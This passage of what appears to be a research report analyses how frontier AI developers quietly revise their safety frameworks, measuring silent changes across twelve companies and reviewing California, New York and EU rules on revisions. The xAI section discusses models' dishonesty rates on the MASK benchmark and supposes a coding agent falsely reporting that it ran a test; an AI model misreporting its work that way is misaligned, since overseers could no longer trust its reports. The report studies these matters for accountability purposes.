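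Meta also lowered the bar for reaching these levels, and disclosed that in the log too. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor. The test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute to" one, which means being a material factor. More models should therefore count as high risk, but Meta can release them if its safeguards are good enough.

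The change for high-risk models may be smaller in practice than the new label suggests. In version 1.1, Meta followed "Do not release" with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate, and presumably could have released the model after that. Version 2 states what Meta needs before an external release, including strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks.

Meta gives no reason in the change log for dropping "Do not release", although it promises in the framework to record a justification there for each modification. Its announcement the next day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new version "more rigorous" and said that it strengthened deployment decisions, but did not mention that Meta had replaced its two firmest instructions.

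The log also omits the earlier replacement. Its entry for February 2025 reads "Initial version", and there is no entry for March. When Meta describes the old scope, it quotes a definition covering models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This agrees with the replacement file, so a reader would assume that the framework had never covered models that only matched the frontier. Version 2 partly closes that gap in coverage by including any model that Meta trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and any that is likely to be as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards.

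### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI published its first draft on 10 February 2025. Gallagher describes the draft as mostly placeholders and reports that a fuller version followed in August. The company identifies its versions by date and has never published an account of what changed between them. Across the four revisions, Zhu counted 88 material changes. In 43 of them, xAI weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, but in the other 45 it strengthened a commitment or added a new one. It therefore did not publicise its improvements either.

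Readers given a partial list of changes may think they don't need to compare the texts themselves, whereas readers given no account of the changes at least know that they have to. But in August 2025 xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them, and nothing it published would have pointed readers to the change.

The August version also contained an unusually clear rule. To be acceptable for deployment, a system had to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The limit was generous, since a model could answer dishonestly in 49 per cent of the tests and still pass. But because the rule set a numerical limit on a named test, anyone who saw a model's score could tell whether the model met it.

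| Date | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | xAI adopted the limit |
| About a week later | It released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent |
| Later | It released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent |
| 30 December 2025 | It kept the limit in its revised framework |
| 30 June 2026 | It replaced the limit with a qualitative test |

xAI justified releasing Grok Code Fast 1 by saying that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for writing code. The rule as Zhu quotes it, from the December version, refers to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. xAI's argument has some logic, because a model that only completes lines of code has fewer opportunities to mislead people in conversation. Gallagher, who reports the scores, responds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, carrying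 out tasks on its own, as coding models often do. A dishonest agent could, for instance, report that it had run a test when it had not.

Grok 4.1 Thinking's score of 49 per cent was just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the limit only makes sense if it is the rate of dishonesty. A model that was honest in 49 per cent of the tests and dishonest in the rest would have failed. Such mistakes are easy to make because people can score the benchmark for either honesty or dishonesty. Meta's version 2, for example, gives "at least 40% on MASK" as an illustrative threshold. If that figure is the share of tests without a dishonest answer, it would allow a dishonesty rate of up to 60 per cent, which is looser than xAI's limit.

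Under its June 2026 text, xAI decides whether each risk is acceptable by applying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a "margin of security". The passage that replaced the limit contains no figure or named benchmark. Systemic risk is a term from EU law, so xAI may have rewritten the passage to fit European requirements. It may also have decided that MASK was a poor guide to the danger, or that developers could train their models to do well on it. Any of these could be a good reason, but xAI has not explained the change.

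xAI first argued that its limit did not apply to a model, then released another that narrowly met it, and finally removed it. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 was the easiest of these decisions to challenge, because Gallagher could set a published score against a published limit. The company may still run MASK on its models and refuse to release any that score 50 per cent or more. But if its next model gave dishonest answers in 60 per cent of the tests, critics could no longer use that score alone to show that xAI had broken its own rule.

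## Outside monitoring and a measurement of silent changes at twelve developers

Outsiders discovered many of the unannounced changes described so far by comparing two versions of a document. A few organisations now watch for such changes or grade companies' safety policies. In September 2026 Zhu measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account of it. In the eight traced revisions that came with an account, the developers did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes, and gave no sign of 30 per cent.

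### The Watchtower

The Midas Project describes itself as a nonprofit that monitors technology companies and advocates for responsible development. It runs the Watchtower, a public log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits, and of apparent violations. Gallagher, writing for the project, describes OpenAI evading its rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, xAI ignoring its limit on dishonesty, and Anthropic changing its rule on pausing. The project also questions companies, as it did Google about Deep Think.

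A log like this can prove that a company made a particular edit, and can alert people while they still have time to object. It cannot show what share of edits go unannounced, because nobody has counted the announced ones too. Zhu adds that the project has not defined a measure, reported how reliable its classifications are, or tested whether companies are less likely to announce some kinds of change than others. The project also campaigns, so it has more reason to look for weakened promises than for strengthened ones.

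### Scores and grades

Stelling and colleagues drew their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They applied the criteria to twelve frameworks and produced 780 scores, each with a quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible criteria cannot be the only reason for the low scores.

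All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance gives readers a reference point for spotting later weakening. A company that never states its tolerance can accept more risk without changing the text of its policy.

The scores assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they involve subjective judgement. Each score covers only one version of a framework. Zhu reports that Stelling and colleagues listed the changes between versions for only two companies, which happened to revise their frameworks during the study. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that scored 34 per cent, and the old score does not describe the new text. Even a new score can miss a revision if a company replaces one commitment with another of equal weight or changes something that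 none of the 65 criteria covers. Zhu therefore asks people who score frameworks to state which version they used and to score again after each revision.

The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic came first overall with a C+. On safety frameworks, the grades ran from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which has published a framework.

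The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". The version histories broadly support this, but the original pledges were very different. Anthropic had promised to pause, whereas Google DeepMind had said only that a response plan might include pausing. The institute's summary also reports that "reviewers" thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the board, but in the detailed findings this is one reviewer's opinion about Anthropic.

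The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and must assume companies' official reports are truthful. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights for others to adapt. The institute also took some of its evidence on frameworks from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

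A grade does not show how openly a company announced a change. The institute describes both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's changes as retreats, but Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, while Google DeepMind did not mention dropping its clause on pausing. Distinguishing open changes from silent ones requires comparing each change with what the company said about it.

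### The documents Zhu collected

Zhu's collection contains 43 framework files from the twelve developers: 31 labelled versions, nine replacements posted under an existing label, and three Korean-language texts from Naver. Zhu used the developers' own pages and the Internet Archive to establish which versions existed, and did not infer versions from gaps in the numbering. Zhu also published a hash of each retrieved file.

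The collection also lists nine companion documents, which help show whether a commitment dropped from a framework was moved to another document. Zhu could not retrieve three of these, all earlier versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic publishes a changelog for that framework but had withdrawn the older versions from the portal that hosts it, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

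Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions to compare. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs for the main results. The other seven included all five for which Anthropic had published a redline, and Zhu traced one of those separately as a test.

### From a sentence to a code

Zhu compared the policies commitment by commitment, matching each one in the earlier version to its counterpart in the later version, then looking for commitments that were new in the later version. A plain statement of practice, such as "we test our models", counts as strongly as one with "must", because policies often express standing commitments this way. The comparison produced 710 rows, each with the commitment's text from both versions where it existed.

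The table illustrates the six kinds of material change with cases described earlier, except that the example for disclosure is from the invented framework.

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Meta stops covering models that only match the frontier |
| Threshold or trigger | Google DeepMind removes "2x" from its research threshold |
| Actor | xAI no longer promises that outsiders will test its safeguards |
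| Strength of obligation | "Will be updated" becomes "may be updated" |
| Disclosure | "The results" becomes "a summary of the results" |
| Consequence | Meta's "Do not release" becomes "Deploy with mitigations" |

Zhu considered two simpler methods, counting every edit and looking only at verbs. The first would have counted spelling corrections together with changes of obligation. The second would have missed most of the material changes, because they altered something other than the strength of the obligation.

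Zhu then coded each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means that the commitment survived only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu coded it as weakened and flagged it as mixed.

Zhu classified a material change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account identified the commitment, or a specific group containing it, but not the direction or substance of the change. It was silent if the account did not point to it at all. General remarks such as "key improvements include refined processes" did not count. Neither did posts by employees in a personal capacity, which excluded Karnofsky's explanation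 of Anthropic's version 3.0.

Microsoft's February 2026 revision contains a typical partial announcement. The company used to promise a discussion every six months on how its framework might need to improve, and now promises one at least every twelve months. In the changelog, Microsoft describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which discloses that the interval has changed but not that it has doubled.

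### Two rates, and OpenAI as an example

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 42 material changes between OpenAI's Beta framework and version 2. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and made 10 silently. The strict rate of silent change, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is 0.57 (24 of 42), and the lenient rate, which does not, is 0.24 (10 of 42).

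The ten silent changes include the footnote on models derived from other models and the weaker commitment on outside access. The 18 announced changes include the clause on competitors with weaker safeguards. The changelog entry for that clause was vague, but Zhu also counted OpenAI's clearer announcement post as part of the account of the change.

The lenient rate suits a reader who will compare the texts and only needs to know where to look. Someone who relies on the changelog alone needs the strict rate, because they cannot tell from a partial announcement whether a promise became weaker.

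### Results by revision

In the table, "weakened" is the share of changed commitments that the developer weakened, removed or relocated. It leaves out new commitments.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Announced | Partial | Silent | Strict rate (95% interval) | Lenient rate | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 (0.45–0.66) | 0.15 | 0.82 |
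| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 (0.57–0.76) | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 (0.42–0.71) | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 (0.58–0.87) | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 (0.31–0.66) | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 (0.56–0.76) | 0.42 | 0.46 |
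| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 (0.65–0.95) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 (0.51–0.85) | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 (0.59–0.69) | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.65 |

Of the 392 material changes that could be compared with a developer's published account, 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%, interval 26% to 35%) on the lenient one. Developers partially announced about a third of the changes. xAI has no rate because it published no account to compare with its changes. Naver's figures are less reliable than the others because Zhu had only a summary page for its 2024 framework, so some commitments counted as new may already have been in that framework.

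The intervals estimate how much the rates might have varied if the same habits had produced slightly different revisions, since Zhu was not sampling from a larger set. The interval for all eight revisions is probably too narrow because it treats the 392 changes as independent, even though one decision about how to write a changelog affects dozens of them.

On the strict reading, changes to governance were silent most often (0.78), and changes to the range of capabilities or risks a developer evaluates were silent least often (0.46). Zhu did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

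The strict rate was 0.60 for the three revisions before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 0.67 for the five after it. This is weak evidence about the law's effect because three of the later revisions came from companies not in the earlier group.

### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed (75 per cent, with an interval of 70 to 80). The result doesn't depend on any one company, since the share stays between 67 and 78 per cent whichever developer is left out. Leaving out the mixed changes, which Zhu had by rule coded as weakened, lowers the share to 70 per cent.

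But the developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's version 2. If each addition counts as a strengthening, the 230 weakenings are 48 per cent of the total. A simple count also can't show whether a new duty to write a report makes up for a lost duty to pause. The figures therefore don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall, only that developers who materially changed an existing commitment were much more likely to weaken it than to strengthen it.

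On the strict reading, weakenings were also silent more often (130 of 187, or 0.70) than strengthenings (28 of 54, or 0.52) or additions (94 of 151, or 0.62). The odds that a change was silent were 130 to 57 for weakenings and 28 to 26 for strengthenings, which gives an odds ratio of 2.12. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.022 by Fisher's exact test.

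That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test also treats every change as independent. Zhu avoids relying on such a test for this reason when comparing forms of account, but uses one here. Counting revisions instead of changes avoids the problem. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, all but Anthropic's first. If each revision were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. Some of the seven also rest on very few strengthenings. OpenAI's revision had two, and Anthropic's version 3.0 had four, of which three were silent, compared with 77 per cent of its 56 weakenings.

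On the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears. Developers gave no sign of 61 of the 187 weakenings (33 per cent) and 16 of the 54 strengthenings (30 per cent; p = 0.74). The gap on the stricter reading comes from partial announcements, which make up 37 per cent of the weakenings and 22 per cent of the strengthenings.

For example, suppose a company writes "We have strengthened our rules on testing" when it has made two rules stricter and two looser. Under Zhu's rules, the two stricter ones count as announced, because the stated direction fits them. The two looser ones count as only partially announced, because readers know where to look but have the wrong idea of what happened. The strict rate is zero for the strengthenings and 1 for the weakenings, while the lenient rate is zero for both. The announcement would mislead readers, but the company would not have left out the subject.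 The evidence fits this kind of favourable generalisation better than a habit of omitting bad news.

### Lists, prose and redlines

The study does not establish that a list of changes reveals more than a blog post. The strict rate was 0.61 for the five revisions with lists (interval 0.55 to 0.67) and 0.70 for the three with prose (0.62 to 0.77). To test whether chance could explain this gap, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as prose, and 13 per cent of them produced a gap at least as large as the real one. On the lenient reading the rates were nearly equal, at 0.29 for lists and 0.32 for prose.

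Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account than on its length. Revisions with more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would mean an exactly reversed order. The correlation with length was weaker, at −0.24. For version 3.0, Anthropic published more than 14,000 words containing three distinct items and left 58 of the 86 material changes silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind used 358 words and six items for version 3.1 and had the lowest rate of all.

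However, Microsoft also published six items and had the highest rate. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes, the correlation shrank to −0.13. Eight revisions are too few to settle the question. A list probably helps only if its items describe individual changes, because an item such as "more detail on our risk management process" can cover several changes without identifying any of them.

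A redline avoids this problem because it marks every edit. Zhu therefore gave all five of Anthropic's redlined revisions a rate of zero by definition, and tested that assumption by tracing the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of the 61 commitments, Anthropic had kept 56 unchanged in substance, weakened four and added one. The redline marked 15 passages, of which nine made up the five material changes and six contained editorial or otherwise immaterial edits.

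Without the redline, two of the five changes would have been silent on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading. Anthropic published nothing that gave the direction of those two changes. Elsewhere, Zhu counts a change as announced only if an account gives its direction, and by that standard the redlined revision would have a strict rate of 0.40 instead of zero. The zero means only that readers could find every change. Zhu acknowledges that the definition is partly circular.

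### How far the coding can be trusted

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, with help on the first pass from a language model in Anthropic's Claude family. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after checking 45 of them and changing one. Three fresh runs of the model repeated the first pass without access to the earlier codes. Zhu reread the passages for the 249 rows where any run disagreed with Zhu's codes. New copies of the model then coded those rows blind, and Zhu reviewed the 92 on which they disagreed and changed 37.

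As a last check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. The study measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two models' agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it. They disagreed with Zhu on about 24 per cent of the announcement decisions, when chance would have produced disagreement on about 59 per cent, so alpha is roughly 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.59. Both announcement scores are below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions.

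Almost all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, the distinction that determines the strict rate. On the sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 0.52 and 0.55, compared with 0.58 from Zhu's. The share of changed commitments coded as weakened was also lower, at 78 and 77 per cent compared with Zhu's 85.

The boundary between partially announced and silent changes also moved during the study. The re-examination lowered the lenient rate from 0.53 to 0.30, mainly because Zhu reclassified 80 changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. These corrections made the developers look better, which is evidence against Zhu having steered the coding towards a dramatic result. But Zhu wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the answer and made the final decision on every disputed row.

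Agreement between versions of Claude is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because related models may share the same mistakes. The models were also coding changes made by their own developer, since Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the documents, codes and coding instructions, so other researchers can repeat the work with human readers.

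The rate also depends on how finely one divides a document. If a developer rewrites a paragraph containing three commitments and describes the change in one vague changelog line, Zhu counts three changes that were not fully announced. Grouping the changes by section gives 170 units. If a section counts as announced when at least one of its changes is, the strict rate falls to 0.49 (interval 0.42 to 0.57) and the lenient rate to 0.20. If a section counts as silent when more than half its changes are, the strict rate is 0.58. The rate for individual commitments is relevant to a reader who depends on a particular promise, while the rate for sections better describes how well a developer's account of its changes covers the whole document.

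Finally, Zhu has no comparable figures for any other field, so the study can't show whether 64 per cent is unusual. The lists of changes in Internet standards or company privacy policies might do no better under the same rules. Parts of the list in the 1999 HTTP standard, for example, were just as general.

### Two explanations

Zhu takes one possible explanation from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" to describe how, in a specialised organisation, each group sees its own part of the work and nobody sees all the deviations together. A safety policy may pass through security engineers, biologists, lawyers and managers. Whoever writes the changelog describes the changes the company intended, and may not know that somebody softened a verb in another section. This would account for the many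 partial announcements, in which a developer names a theme but not the commitments that changed under it. It doesn't explain why weakenings are less visible than strengthenings.

The other explanation comes from research on organisations that present a formal structure to outsiders but work differently in practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in 1977, and Nils Brunsson later called it organised hypocrisy. Such an organisation has a reason to publicise a new safety committee and say less about a looser threshold. Zhu thinks this explanation better fits the difference between weakenings and strengthenings, but does not conclude that anyone meant to mislead. The people who write the changelog may be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

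The lenient result makes it harder to choose between the two explanations. Developers who wanted to hide weakened commitments would probably omit them from their accounts more often than strengthened ones, but the developers in fact omitted both at almost the same rate. A writer who sincerely believes that a revision improves the policy, and who has not traced each commitment through it, could produce the same pattern by describing every theme as an improvement. Internal drafts would help distinguish the explanations by showing whether the writers had a full list of the changes and cut the unwelcome ones.

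The wish to look good does not explain everything, in any case, since OpenAI and xAI also left improvements unannounced.

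## Laws that require developers to publish and justify changes

California and the European Union now regulate how the largest AI developers revise their safety frameworks, and New York will join them on 1 January 2027. All three sets of rules allow a developer to weaken its framework without warning the public beforehand or listing every commitment it has changed.

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
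|---|---|---|---|
| When must the developer give notice? | Within 30 days of a material modification | Within 30 days of a material modification | Within five business days of approving an update, to the EU's AI Office |
| Must it list every change? | No, but it must publish the new text and a justification | No, but it must publish the new text and a justification | No, but it must write a changelog describing how and why the framework changed |
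| May it weaken the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the framework stays "at least state-of-the-art" |
| Who can take action? | The state attorney general, if the developer breaks the act | The state attorney general, if the developer breaks the act | The European Commission |

### California's 30 days

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a framework explaining its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. It must also follow that framework, so failing to keep a commitment in it can now violate the law.

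A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer could relax a testing rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March, and publish the new text on 30 March. It would meet the deadline, but on the day of the release the public could read only the old rule.

It is unclear whether the developer broke the law on 10 March, because the act does not specify whether a company must comply with the text on its website or the latest text it has approved. The attorney general could argue that the duties to publish a framework and to comply with it must refer to the same document. The developer could reply that a 30-day period makes little sense if a modification has no effect until publication. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy avoids the problem by requiring publication on or before the date a change takes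 effect, which is stricter than the law.

### What counts as a material modification

The act does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Zhu applies the term "material change" to each commitment separately, whereas the act applies its term to the framework as a whole. Google DeepMind materially changed a commitment in Zhu's sense when it replaced "will be updated" with "may be updated" in its rule on safety cases. A company could argue that changing one verb in a long document does not materially modify the framework, and could say the same of a dozen other small edits.

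The act gives no agency the power to settle the question by regulation. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

How much detail the justification needs is also uncertain. The company must justify "that modification", which is hard to do without identifying the change, so a court might expect a separate reason for each material change. But a company that rewrote twenty commitments could call the whole revision one modification and give one reason. Zhu thinks a general explanation would be enough and considers this the rule's main weakness.

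Another part of the act, which may give readers more protection, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that it had strengthened its testing rules when it had loosened half of them, the attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading. The developer would have a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A change that the developer never mentions is harder to challenge under this rule, because there may be no statement to call misleading.

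### Penalties and who can seek them

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the framework rules cover. In the earlier calculation about quiet weakening, the fine adds to C, the cost of getting caught. The fine alone would rarely outweigh the benefit of releasing a major model on time, though a company might also be fined for several violations and suffer damage to its reputation.

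Only the attorney general can sue. A watchdog can accuse a company of breaking its framework, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex, but cannot take the case to court. A developer that weakens one of its rules does not violate the revision requirement, and cannot be penalised under it, if it publishes the new text on time with a justification and still covers the ten subjects.

Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. They are among the people most likely to know if a company has begun following a rule it has not yet published. Outside auditors might have found this too, but legislators dropped several requirements in response to opposition, including independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

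### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's rule on revisions almost word for word. It sets the same 30-day deadline, also leaves "material modification" undefined, and likewise requires developers to comply with the framework they publish.

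California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that replaced a numerical threshold with a general phrase might therefore still comply with California's law but have more trouble complying with New York's.

The penalties are slightly higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The act does not give private citizens a right to sue.

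A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will carry out the act. The office can make regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that companies send it their frameworks. It might therefore be able to require more informative explanations of revisions without new legislation. From 2028, it must report each year on frontier AI safety and recommend any changes to the act.

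### The EU's changelog

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working groups were led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets out one way to meet those duties, though companies may choose another. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission was due to gain powers to enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

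A company that signs the Code must include a changelog, a version number and the date with "any update" to its framework. This requirement is broader than the American rules because it applies whether or not the change is material. A signatory that replaced its framework under the same version number, as Meta did in 2025, would not comply.

The changelog must describe "how and why" the framework changed, but the Code does not specify how much detail this requires. Microsoft's note that it was "adjusting the update cadence" partly describes how its framework changed, but omits that the interval between reviews had doubled. The AI Office could object that such an entry is too vague. Under its recitals, the Code should be read in a way that serves its purpose of assessing and reducing risk, and an entry that conceals the direction of a change does little for that purpose.

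The company must also assess its framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or its compliance has become materially inadequate. A serious incident or a safeguard that no longer works well could be such a reason. The assessment must cover whether the framework will suit the company's models over the next year, and any times the company did not follow it and why. If a company missed a testing deadline and then extended it, as Anthropic did in 2024, the assessment should therefore also record the missed deadline.

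A legal minimum can also encourage companies to relax their own stricter promises. Microsoft gave "regulatory obligations" as its reason for reviewing its framework half as often, although neither the Code nor California's law prevents more frequent reviews.

### The limit on weakening

Of the three, only the EU sets a standard that a revised framework must meet. Signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time.

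The state-of-the-art standard changes as the field does. A company may replace an outdated test with a better one, even if that means deleting an old commitment. But if every leading company dropped the same safeguard, the AI Office would find it harder to show that the safeguard was still state of the art, because it could cite research but no competitor that still used it.

The Code also lets each company write its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A company must justify these criteria, but it could loosen them and argue that the framework as a whole still met the standard. The Code does not require each commitment to stay at least as strict as before.

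### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

A signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework, and to every update, within five business days of the text being "confirmed". A text is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the company decides when the five days begin. The company must describe that approval process in the framework.

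The public may see much less, because a company has to publish only a summarised version of the framework and its updates, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. The Code does not explicitly require the summary to include the changelog.

The AI Office can check a changelog against the full text of both versions, while outsiders may have neither the texts nor the changelog. Zhu points out that the office already receives the information needed to calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory. Publishing those rates would help readers judge how far to trust each company's account without revealing the confidential passages. The Code does not require the office to publish them.

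### One framework for the law and another by choice

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said the framework would meet the requirements of SB 53 and other laws, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

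In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". The document is OpenAI's official framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework also remains in force, and OpenAI says it includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

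Under SB 53, the document a company designates as its framework affects which changes it has to justify. The act had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. But Anthropic had designated its separate compliance framework under the act, not the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the act covers only the designated document, Anthropic had no legal duty to justify the removal, although it did publish its reasons.

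One could argue against that view because the act defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. A company could answer that the act requires it to publish "a" framework, and that it has done so. The ban on misleading statements depends less on which document counts as the framework, since it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

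### Is the binding text the thinner one?

The main objection to having two documents is that the company can put its firmest promises in the voluntary one, which it can legally break, and write the binding one as loosely as the law allows. There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy called for plans to audit the company's security, including sampling-based checks of whether its controls worked and regular tests by "industry-renowned" experts. Version 3.0 dropped these commitments. Zhu found their nearest counterpart in the compliance framework, which describes controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". That description has legal force, but it would be much harder to prove that Anthropic had violated it.

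The two documents also differ on notice. Anthropic's voluntary policy commits it to publishing changes by the day they take effect. Its compliance framework commits it to providing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. SB 53 sets the same deadline but doesn't require a changelog. Since Anthropic must comply with its own framework, the attorney general could presumably enforce the changelog commitment.

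The compliance framework, though, covers a wider range of risks than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers cyberattacks, for which the policy has had no threshold since version 3.0, and since March 2026 it has included early risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Readers therefore cannot assume that either document is the stricter one on every subject.

There is also a good case for keeping a company's voluntary safety policy separate from the document the law requires. If every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a penalty, lawyers would have reason to remove any goal the company might miss, and a company forced to merge the two documents might delete its voluntary promises. A separate voluntary policy lets the company set ambitious goals and experiment with new methods, and it can cover risks that legislators have not considered.

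That argument explains why a company might want a voluntary policy, but not why the binding text should be vague. A company can also use a single document for California and the EU. A model framework from METR (2025) combines requirements from both, marks where each part comes from, and includes a changelog section.

### A changelog without the old texts

The compliance framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, shows how closely the binding document follows the voluntary one.

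| Version | Date | Main changes listed | Relation to the Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version | None stated |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four categories; added early tiers for harmful manipulation | None stated, but it came six days after version 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons | Gives the same reason for the weapons change as version 3.3 |
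| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again | Matches the threshold to version 3.4 |

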